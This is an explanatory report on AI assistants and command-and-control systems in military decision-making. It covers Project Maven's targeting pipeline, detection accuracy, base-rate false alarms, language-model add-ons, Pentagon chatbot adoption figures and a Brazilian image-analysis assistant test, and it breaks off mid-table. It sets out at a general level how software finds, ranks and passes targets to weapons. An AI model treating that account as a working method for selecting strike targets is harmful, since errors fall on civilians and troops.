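# AI assistants and command-and-control systems in military decision-making, from the individual officer to national leaders

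## What are military AI assistants and command-and-control systems, and who uses them?

Command and control is the military term for how a commander learns what is happening, makes decisions, gives orders and monitors how others carry them out. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes two official definitions. NATO's centres on the commander's authority, responsibilities and activities, while the American one also includes the people, equipment, communications and procedures through which a commander works. Commanders do most of this with a staff of officers and specialists who collect information, plan and write orders. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a US Army paper on large-scale combat, reports that some divisions are authorised to have more than 580 staff.

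AI is used in this work in two main forms. An assistant is a tool that one person questions directly, today usually through a chat window connected to a large language model. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that writes, summarises and answers questions in ordinary language. A command-and-control system is the shared software on which a whole headquarters keeps its map, reports, target lists and orders, and many of these systems now include AI.

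Military AI assistants and command-and-control systems are decision-support systems, software that gathers data and offers information, options or recommendations to a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sort the software's functions into describing (filtering reports, flagging the important ones), predicting (where enemy troops may move) and prescribing (which action to take). Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" presumes the software strengthens the human role, though in some cases it seems to shrink it.

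### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses that term for weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. These weapons don't have to use AI, and some definitions include landmines.

Suppose the software behind a drone's camera mislabels a tractor as a rocket launcher. If the drone is an autonomous weapon, it may attack the tractor at once. If the software only supports a decision, a marker appears on a screen, and harm follows only if somebody believes the marker and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the weapon's risk direct and the decision-support system's risk indirect. They add that the distinction can become unclear in use. Older air-defence systems, for example, advise their crews when automatic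 firing is switched off and fire by themselves when it is switched on.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before the machine or the unit carries it out. In a looser arrangement, the machine acts while a person watches and can override it. A decision-support system has a human in the loop almost by definition, since its output has no effect until someone uses it. But that person may not check the output carefully. Blanchard and Bruun worry that an operator can become a "passive approver" through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

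In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, whose "expert systems" followed rules written by specialists and could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators allowed it. Fixed rules can fail, as they did in the 2003 Iraq War, when Patriot algorithms mistook a British Tornado jet's manoeuvres for a missile attack and the battery shot the jet down (Trabucco and Larsen). In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning, software that learns from examples, to find objects in drone footage. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control platform that grew out of the project, in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that this test "did not go especially well", but that by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting, and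 by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top tier of American military headquarters, held licences. By 2024, companies were also marketing products that used language models. Palantir, which builds Maven, was advertising one called AIP, and Scale AI was marketing Donovan, a chatbot that a government can adapt to its own classified data (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*).

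### Four levels of command

Armed forces usually distinguish tactical, operational and strategic levels. NATO uses "tactical" for the level where units fight battles and engagements, and "operational" for the level where headquarters plan the campaigns that connect those battles to a strategic aim. Chat assistants make it useful to add the individual as a level below these.

An intelligence analyst who starts a shift with forty overnight reports decides what goes into the morning summary and what can wait. The analyst has minutes or a few hours, and works from the documents and messages their clearance allows. A typical request to the assistant would be to find the reports that mention bridging equipment and check whether any of them contradict each other.

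A tactical unit can be anything from a small group of soldiers to a division of ten thousand or more, and the commander on the spot decides. An air-defence crew may have seconds to act, while a division plans its next fight over days. Information comes from the unit's own sensors, drones and radio reports, and much of it is incomplete and some already out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that software should tell an air defender which objects in the sky might be threats and which friendly units can intercept them.

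In an operational headquarters (a corps, a theatre command or an alliance command), a general or admiral decides on the advice of a large staff, mostly about what will happen several days from now. The staff draws on reports from every subordinate unit, satellites, allies and supply records. The American air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's list of sorties, takes 72 hours, so a target that enters the normal cycle waits three or four days for aircraft. *Beyond Targeting* gives a first-hand account of how this delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Many questions at this level do not concern targets, such as which artillery units will run out of ammunition first and how to reach them.

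National leaders, meaning heads of government with their ministers and military chiefs, decide whether to fight at all and how far to go. They may have weeks to prepare a war but only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. The information they receive has already passed through many people, and they weigh it together with diplomacy and domestic politics. A natural question for them is how the other side would respond to a strike on a particular base. Little is publicly known about AI at this level. Nadibaidze and colleagues list early warning, wargaming and the analysis of possible plans among its uses, but found that most reported cases up to September 2024 came from the operational and tactical levels.

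Questions get harder for a machine to answer at higher levels of command. An air-defence computer predicts the path of an object that obeys physical laws, and engineers can test its predictions. But nobody has comparable data on how a particular government will respond to a particular strike. Probasco and colleagues compare such questions to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, where more data may tell you the odds but the next move stays uncertain.

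### How a staff makes a plan

Staffs plan by a fixed procedure, and AI tools are used within its steps. The US Army's procedure is called the military decision-making process. According to *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook for junior leaders, it begins when a unit receives a mission. The chief of staff works out the time available and draws up a timeline, the commander gives initial guidance, and headquarters sends a short warning order so that subordinate units can start preparing.

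Mission analysis comes next, and the handbook divides it into eighteen steps. Staff officers read the higher headquarters' order to identify stated and implied tasks. They study the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilian population, list their constraints, and separate facts from assumptions. They finish by writing a problem statement, a mission statement and a list of what the commander most needs to find out.

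The staff then develops several courses of action, which are possible plans for the same mission. It wargames each one, move by move, against the enemy's likely responses, then compares them against criteria it fixed during mission analysis. The commander approves one, perhaps with changes, and the staff writes it up as an operation order. Software can help at each step. It can pull the tasks out of a long order, draft or criticise a course of action, and fill in the rigid formats that orders require.

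Staffs seldom have the time this procedure assumes. The Center for Army Lessons Learned observed that units under time pressure often leave out steps, and most of the Army's trainers think this often damages the mission. A decade later, Harrell finds the same habit in observations of division staffs in exercises. Planners go from a rough course of action straight to picking targets, skipping the wargame. Harrell estimates that a well-staffed planning cell, which has only nine authorised posts, needs about two days for the full process.

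A division also plans several fights at once. One cell controls the current battle, another finishes the plan for the next, and the planning cell works on the ones after that. Harrell's example is the US 9th Infantry Division in Normandy in June 1944. Under today's organisation, one cell would have been moving the division through another division's lines while a second finished the orders for a river crossing and the planning cell prepared the attacks on the far side.

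### From a possible target to a strike

Targeting has its own cycle, which runs alongside planning and draws on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on targeting, divides the cycle into six phases. An invented example shows how they work.

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance: slow the enemy's armoured advance, and let a named deputy approve the target list.
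2. The staff develops and ranks targets. Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply, nominate a depot, check what it is and who uses it, and give it a place on a prioritised list.
3. Specialists compare the available means of attack. Putting a depot out of use for a week and destroying it for good may call for different weapons.
4. The commander decides and assigns a force.
5. The assigned unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
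6. Analysts assess the result, and their finding may send the depot back onto the list.

Several sections of the staff share the work. Intelligence provides and checks the information, operations coordinates, and logistics assesses supplies. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may shoot.

This sequence describes deliberate targeting, which covers targets the staff knows about in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during the current day's operations, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a barn. The targeting crew must find the launcher, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage it and assess the result, sometimes within minutes, which leaves less time for each check.

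An autonomous weapon belongs to the execution phase of targeting, while decision-support software can be used in nearly every phase. If a program ranks a depot as a high-priority target on Monday, it has helped to shape Thursday's strike, even though a person approved each stage in between. Blanchard and Bruun argue more generally that the decision to use force can begin well before the phase in which anyone fires. The human in the loop is therefore often a chain of people, each relying partly on the previous check.

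### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

Most claims about the speed of military AI refer to the "OODA loop" described by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A person or organisation in a fight observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then observes the result and starts again. The side that completes the loop faster creates problems for its opponent faster than the opponent can solve them. AI seems well suited to speeding up the loop because software can read and sort sensor data and pass on orders far faster than a staff can.

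Boyd's own picture of the loop was more complex. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, an essay on Boyd's papers, describes a June 1995 sketch with orientation at the centre and feedback running between the parts. Heritage, culture, earlier experience and new information all shape orientation. On this view, a faster feed of reports speeds up observation but may not improve understanding. Daniels (2021) raised a similar objection in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, arguing that the loop's emphasis on speed leads people to ignore the limits of the technology.

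White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues that AI is turning the decision loop into a straight line from prediction to action. The human's role is to set a confidence threshold beforehand, and the system acts once a prediction passes it. The examples already in use are air defences such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and attack drones in Ukraine that steer themselves over the last stretch. At headquarters level, White points to software that proposes plans with a confidence level for each. White expects commanders there to move towards authorising actions in advance, but software whose plans a commander can still refuse is decision support, so for staffs this change is still a forecast.

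### One desk or a whole headquarters

Suppose a chat assistant overstates how much weight a bridge can carry. The mistake goes into one officer's draft, where a colleague who knows the bridge may catch it. If the same figure enters the shared system, the route planners send tanks that way, the supply officers schedule trucks behind them, and the commander's map shows a crossing that the tanks can't use. None of them has reason to doubt the others, because they are all reading the same entry.

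Headquarters nonetheless want these systems because they let staffs share information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions: it takes in all kinds of data, generates information for each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that follow a decision, shares its knowledge, and connects directly to other military systems. Older air planning methods relied on spreadsheets and slides, which staffs at different commands struggled to keep consistent, and a bomb aimed using an outdated copy can kill civilians or friendly troops. A single shared record removes that danger, but staffs can no longer catch errors by happening to notice that their separate copies disagree.

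Maven can exchange data with the software that directs American artillery. Once a person approves, Maven sends target details and firing orders straight to the guns. This removes the need to retype the information, which caused delays and errors but also meant that one more person saw the coordinates.

The two kinds of tool are now merging. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of a single chat window for identifying enemy units, analysing intelligence, drafting courses of action and sending commands to an uncrewed vehicle. An officer still questions such a product individually, but the answer can enter the common picture or become an order with very few steps in between.

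## How does such a system turn data into a recommendation?

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps tested an AI targeting system at Fort Liberty, an Army base in North Carolina. The AI scanned satellite pictures and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a wheeled rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Maven now takes in far more data but follows much the same order of steps.

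Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name the six functions of a decision-support system: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. An invented example shows when the system uses each one. A satellite photographs a quarry at 6:10 a.m., and one corner of the picture shows a truck with rocket tubes, half hidden under a net.

### Getting the picture into the system

Software first tags the picture with a place and a time and puts it on the same map as drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly units. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, found that in 2024 Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the number has grown a lot since.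 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

Mistakes can enter at this point. Suppose a slow link delivers the quarry picture three hours late, and the map shows when the picture arrived instead of when it was taken. Everyone who opens the map will then look for the truck in a place it may have left. Information can also be missing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data such systems need exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, so a recommendation can leave out something that a clerk forty kilometres away knows.

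### Recognising the launcher

A computer-vision model then searches the picture for objects. Developers train the model on a large set of images in which people have marked and labelled each object. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match the human ones. When the model processes a new picture, a step that engineers call inference, it gives each object it detects a location, a label such as "rocket launcher" and a confidence score. Maven draws a yellow box around the object on the user's screen. Somebody must also choose a threshold, the lowest score that produces an alert. With a lower threshold, the system flags more real launchers but also more harmless objects, such as gravel lorries.

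In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director of analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), describes two uses of this technology and considers both mature. Change detection compares a new picture with a baseline and reports differences, such as an object in a quarry that wasn't there last week. Object monitoring follows an object, such as a truck, from one picture to the next. But targeting requires more detail. An analyst counting armour may only need the label "tank", while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. A model that makes such fine distinctions goes out of date as the enemy modifies its vehicles.

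The labels are hard to get right. Manson told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images out of boredom. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

The models also fail on pictures unlike the ones they learned from. Maven's early training data came mostly from the Middle East. When the military used the models in the Philippines, where the background is green and the objects are different, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, they couldn't recognise tanks in snow. Staff collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the models, sometimes overnight. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent, began to recover, but it took time. Manson pointed out that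 this delay matters most in the first days of a war, when an army has few pictures of its enemy in that terrain.

A wrong label can come with a high confidence score. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a general's 2021 account of an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it pictures of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its own scores indicated 90 percent. The score comes from the same training as the label and measures roughly how well an object fits the examples the model learned from, so if those examples were the wrong ones, the score is wrong too. Engineers can correct scores against test pictures, but the correction only holds for pictures like those in the test. Pierson notes that the military has little doctrine on how staff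 should use these scores, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that operators generally have no tool that warns them when an output is more likely to be wrong.

### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, according to Military Times. Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The human figure comes from analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*. The software had already improved by then. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia.

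Nobody seems to have published a newer overall figure. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven without giving a number. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has begun to accredit its image models against formal criteria, and that one of the first two to pass belongs to Maven. Computer vision has advanced quickly, and Pierson writes that newer general-purpose models need far fewer hand-made labels, so the 2024 figure probably understates what the software can do now. But Manson reported in 2026 that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", even for Chinese warships, on which the Pentagon has collected an enormous amount of data. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interfere with tracking.

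The comparison with people is also less precise than it looks, because the Maven team struggled for years to establish how accurate human analysts were. Its members argued that the software's main advantage was covering areas no human team could search. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images its satellites collect in a day.

### Why most alerts can be false

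An operator can't tell from the recognition rate alone how many of the alerts on the screen are right, because that also depends on how rare the object is.

A day's pictures might show 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. A detector that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 objects would produce 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so 31 percent of its alerts (90 of 288) would be right. By another common measure, the detector would look excellent, because it would classify 98 percent of all the objects correctly (9,792 of 10,000).

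The same detector's alerts would be right much more often on an enemy training ground where one vehicle in five is a launcher. It would produce 1,800 correct alerts and 160 false ones, so 92 percent would be right. An operator who learned to trust the software there would trust it far too much over farmland.

Even at 31 percent the detector is useful, since it leaves a person 288 objects to check instead of 10,000. The danger is in treating an alert as a confirmed launcher. A second source of information helps a great deal. Suppose a radio receiver picks up signals typical of a launcher from 80 percent of real launchers and mistakenly from 5 percent of other objects. If the staff acts only on objects that both sources indicate, the numbers change as follows.

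| | Real launchers flagged | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector alone | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Detector and an independent radio source | 72 | 10 | 88% | 28 |
| Detector and a source that repeats half its mistakes | 72 | 99 | 42% | 28 |

The gain depends on the sources being independent. A second camera at the same angle may mistake the same gravel lorry for a launcher, and an intelligence report based on the same picture adds nothing, though it looks like confirmation on the screen. Requiring both sources also means missing more real launchers, so a commander who fears an imminent rocket attack may act on only one source. Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data.

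### Matching, ranking and choosing a weapon

Maven does this matching on a large scale. The software compares the detection in the quarry picture with earlier sightings, intercepted signals, lists of known enemy sites and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. If the records are out of date, the comparison gives a wrong answer and nothing on the screen shows it. A database may still list the quarry as an army depot years after a village school moved into its office building. Outdated records appear to have led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the military's target databases as ageing and raises the idea of an automatic check against public maps, which would flag conflicts for a person to examine. Public maps also contain errors, but mostly different ones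 from those in the military databases.

If the truck still looks like a launcher, an analyst nominates it as a target. The software gathers the supporting material into a folder and helps place the target on a prioritised list. The same process can nominate a problem instead of a target, such as an artillery unit that is about to run out of ammunition. Little is public about how Maven orders its lists, but any such ranking has to turn the commander's priorities into rules or weights. If those priorities change and nobody updates the rules or weights, the list will be in the wrong order.

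The system then suggests a response. In Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a detected target, and the software lists nearby aircraft or launchers and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Computers do this kind of calculation well. Choosing the right weapon for a particular building is harder, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do it reliably for air strikes. The recommendation also depends on data about friendly units. American artillery units record their ammunition in logistics reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so the system may recommend a battery that has no suitable rockets left.

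Two of the six functions determine what other people can see. The enable function lets users build displays for their own jobs, and an officer who filters out low-confidence detections to tidy the map will also remove any faint one that matters. The share function passes the system's records to other headquarters or to allies, removing whatever they lack clearance to read. The removed details may be the ones an ally needs to check the claim. When the XVIII Airborne Corps passed "points of interest" to Ukraine in 2022, the packages often held an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. A receiver with only those details can't judge how clear the original picture was.

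### Approval and the order to fire

A person now has to approve the strike, and what they can check depends partly on how the display looks. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explained that the first Maven models analysed each frame of a drone video separately, so labels flickered on and off as the model recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Designers also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a coloured blob, which could hide whether they were carrying a weapon.

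CSIS describes the human check in Maven as quick and straightforward, but its speed can also make it habitual. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the software several times in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

After approval, the system carries out its last two functions, automate and interface. It fills in the target assignment in the format the firing unit needs and sends it through Maven's direct link to the artillery's software. The crew receives coordinates and a task, and usually has no way to observe the target directly.

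New pictures taken after the strike return to the start of the path, and misreading them can restart the cycle. In Ukraine, Maven's early models couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked. A staff relying on them might have attacked a wreck again or crossed a working tank off its list.

### What a language model adds

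All of these steps can run without a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* says that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than today's language models, and describes Claude, Anthropic's model, as an add-on that works as a sophisticated interface. Palantir supplies Claude to Maven through its AIP product. In 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their defence work. Palantir says its software can run on other companies' models, but a senior Pentagon official said that connecting a new one to classified networks takes a lot of work.

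A language model mainly lets users ask questions in plain words. An officer might type, "Which launchers have we seen within 30 kilometres of the bridge since midnight?" The model turns this into a database search for a type of object, an area and a period of time. Other software runs the search, and the model writes up the results as an answer. Engineers call this a tool call, and the same method lets a model request a route calculation or a list of available aircraft. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists one tool for analysing user-uploaded documents, another for building assistants with access to an organisation's own data, and a third for creating new functions without writing code. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

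In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models are speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. Sources disagree about how close the models come to recommending targets. Defense One, following the reporting of Shashank Joshi of The Economist, writes that Claude gives no direct targeting recommendations and helps coordinate Maven's other parts. Military Times writes that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes, but gives no source for this. Both could be partly right. If a language model requests a ranked list from another program and writes it up with reasons, an engineer would say that the other program did the ranking, while the officer reading the result would see a recommendation from the language model.

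*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) explains how developers connect a model to an organisation's documents. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the chat program resends the whole conversation with every new message. When documents are too long to send, a search program finds the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the request. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is cheaper than retraining the model. The model then writes its answer from those passages and what it learned in training.

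Context can get lost at the search stage. Suppose a report states on page 2 that the quarry contains a launcher, and on page 9 that the source was unreliable. If the search finds only page 2, the answer will be clear but misleading. Similarly, a database search for "launcher" will miss a truck that an analyst entered as "heavy vehicle, possibly military". The answer won't show what is missing in either case.

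Language models can also invent text. Johansson and Riihonen tested Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo. It summarised well, condensing thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. But it gave different answers on different days, and in some conversations it cited sources for claims they did not contain. Today's models are much better, so these results don't show how well they perform. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still list invented text among the risks in 2026, and they would limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order that allies are allowed to read.

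### How software drafts a course of action

Producing a course of action takes more than one search or calculation. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a design that follows the staff procedure step by step. Two of its authors work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

The system starts with the order from the higher headquarters. A language model extracts the stated tasks, purpose and constraints, and proposes implied tasks. If the order is to take a hill so that other units can pass, the model should infer that the unit also needs to secure the road leading there. The paper calls for more precision at this stage than at any other, because misreading the mission produces wrong plans from then on.

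Meanwhile, other software builds a map of the ground from layers of roads, rivers, high ground and weather. To place the enemy on the map, it starts from a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges its forces, with command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery on the far slopes of hills. It adjusts this pattern to the real terrain, adds the units that sensors have found, and estimates where the rest should be. Solid lines mark observed units, and dashed lines mark estimated ones.

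The system next generates several plans. In the paper's example, a battalion must take Hill 500 and Route 1. The enemy has an estimated two companies and a platoon in front and most of another company behind. The ridges run across the battalion's path and favour the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the attack. The program combines possible routes with the available troops and weapons to produce options. It simulates each one against the enemy's most likely plan and compares them by probability of success, expected losses and reliability. The commander receives a recommendation and an account of where each plan gains or loses its advantage.

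Park and colleagues report no experiments and leave testing the design in simulation to later work, so their claim that current AI can generate all possible options is untested. A final estimate of a 70 percent chance of success means that the plan won 70 percent of simulated battles, or that a model trained on past plans gave it that score. Either way, the figure depends on how well the simulation represents this enemy.

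If a later display drops the dashed lines, the staff can no longer tell which units someone saw and which the software guessed. Even with the dashed lines, the software relies on the enemy's doctrine both to fill gaps on the map and to predict what the enemy will do, and that prediction becomes the opponent in the simulation. If an enemy commander hid the artillery somewhere unusual, the map, the prediction and the simulation would all be wrong at once. The map and the simulation would still agree, and the staff could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

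## What does a chat assistant change for one officer or analyst?

Far more people in the US military use a chat assistant than use Maven. In May 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that Maven had over 50,000 users and that GenAI.mil, the portal that offers commercial chat assistants to the whole department, had over 1.2 million (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Most of the uses people describe are paperwork.

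The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was also originally planned for the portal, until the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon ended that plan. Users can also build "agents", which are often just versions of the assistant with standing instructions for one job.

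The portal is for unclassified work, including work with controlled unclassified information, which the government protects but does not classify. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend these models for combat. The department is developing other AI tools for classified networks.

The armed services had already tried assistants of their own. The Air Force released NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024, partly to keep staff from pasting sensitive data into public chatbots. Five months later, officials told DefenseScoop that it was "at its heart, a research experiment". The Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 over security concerns, and the Air Force closed it at the end of that year, after 700,000 people had used it, according to Air &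 Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Army had its own prototype, CamoGPT, from 2024, and TechTarget reported an early count of about 10,000 users.

### What people ask for

Shortly after the launch, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) collected accounts from troops who were using the portal for award recommendations, emails, memos, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal wrote standard operating procedures for his company by giving the assistant an outline and the goal of each part. He said it covered things he hadn't considered, but warned that everything needed proofreading. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans that lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop".

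Another common use is searching the rules. In June 2026 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2026), moved its search tool for more than 50,000 policy documents onto the portal. Army recruiters can ask a separate chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which waiver an applicant needs. The chatbot draws only on approved Army guidance and spares senior recruiters some of these questions, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

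Assistants also write code. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a team that had NIPRGPT produce code and work tickets, which a person then debugged by hand. Assistants can translate too, although Johansson and Riihonen note that other software must first turn intercepted speech into text. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the Pentagon is piloting AI for routine contract language, where about 90 percent of the terms are standard. These documents are the easiest kind for a language model because most of the correct wording already exists in earlier contracts.

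### One situation report, before and after

In this invented example, a brigade is helping with flood relief, and a captain must send the division a situation report at 6 p.m. The mission is unclassified, so the captain may use the portal. A wartime report would usually be classified, so its author would need other tools, such as those built into Maven.

Without an assistant, the captain spends 40 minutes reading and sorting 22 messages from the companies. Two messages conflict about whether a bridge is open, and the captain spends 20 minutes settling that by phone. Typing everything into the division's format takes another 30 minutes. While typing the shelter figures, the captain notices that two companies have each reported 140 people at the same school, and counts them once.

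With an assistant, the captain pastes in the messages and the format and gets a complete draft within a minute. The draft reads well, but it puts 280 people in the school and lists the bridge as open. A careful captain spends 25 minutes comparing the draft with the messages and still makes the phone calls, so the report takes about 46 minutes instead of 90. A captain with another job waiting corrects the heading and sends the draft after five minutes. Both reports look neat to the division, but the second may lead it to send food for 280 people.

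A chat assistant saves an officer or analyst time on sorting and typing, but it can't phone a unit in the field to get missing information. The time it saves on a document therefore depends on how much of the work is rewriting rather than finding things out.

### How many people use the portal

The many user counts Pentagon officials have published don't all measure the same thing. In April 2026, Jacob Glassman, a research official, cited 1.2 million "discrete users" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). On 12 June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

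Eleven days later, CDAO counted 1.6 million people who had used the portal at least once, and "tens of millions" of prompts in its first six months. Even 90 million prompts would be about 56 per person, or roughly two a week, which is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million people using it daily.

GenAI.mil had reached a total of 1.7 million unique users by the end of August, according to Military Times. On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total. Either several hundred thousand people joined within about three weeks of ChatGPT's arrival, or the two counts use different definitions.

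These numbers also reflect pressure from above. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and adopt the tool "immediately", and the Navy ordered its commands to move to the portal by 30 April. Glassman said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into it. Login counts under those conditions show that the portal reached people, but they give very little evidence of whether it helped them.

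### How much time it saves

Officials have also given striking examples of time saved.

| Task | Before | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress | 200 staff hours | 5 hours | Emil Michael, June 2026, in DefenseScoop |
| Corps order for an exercise | 6 to 9 months, larger staff | 6 weeks, nine writers | Testimony to Congress, May 2026, in Military Times |
| Cyber workflow, 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Capt. Ryan Hetrick, November 2026, in MeriTalk |
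| Spot report for the football World Cup | 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Capt. Ryan Hetrick, November 2026, in MeriTalk |

All four examples come from people whose job includes building or promoting these tools. Michael's example was something he imagined an enthusiastic user saying, and he named no particular report. Hetrick leads the task force that built the cyber and spot-report agents.

The corps order is the most substantial of the four. Such orders have historically run to more than 2,000 pages, according to Michael's written testimony (2026). But its writing time was compared with how long these orders used to take, and nobody had a second team write the same order without AI. A fair comparison would also require accounting for text reused from earlier orders and asking the units that received the new one whether they could work from it.

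None of the figures comes from a trial in which similar staff did the same task with and without an assistant, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published one. Glassman told DefenseScoop not to expect "cold, hard metrics" for every gain, and compared the problem to measuring how much Microsoft Word improved on the typewriter. Gains across a whole department may be that hard to measure, but the effect on spot reports is easy to test. Half the duty officers could use the tool for a month while the other half worked as before, and a reviewer who didn't know who had used it could count the errors in their reports.

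### A test in the Brazilian Air Force

In a small Brazilian study from September 2026, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch built an assistant for air force image analysts and evaluated its answers. The analysts identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance pictures by comparing them with a technical manual. They may not send classified pictures or doctrine over outside networks, so the assistant runs on a laptop without an internet connection.

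The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation. For each question, the language model receives at most five passages from the manual, some with written descriptions of its diagrams, and must cite its sources. If an analyst rejects an answer and leaves a comment, the system adds the comment to its later instructions as a rule. During testing, a reviewer asked for numbered lists, and the assistant soon began using them. A mistaken comment would presumably become a rule too.

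Four analysts (two officers and two enlisted), each with at least four years' experience, took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the manual's basics with the manual open. The researchers gave the assistant the same questions twice, once asking only for the letter of the right answer and once also asking for a short written justification.

| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
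| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Assistant, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
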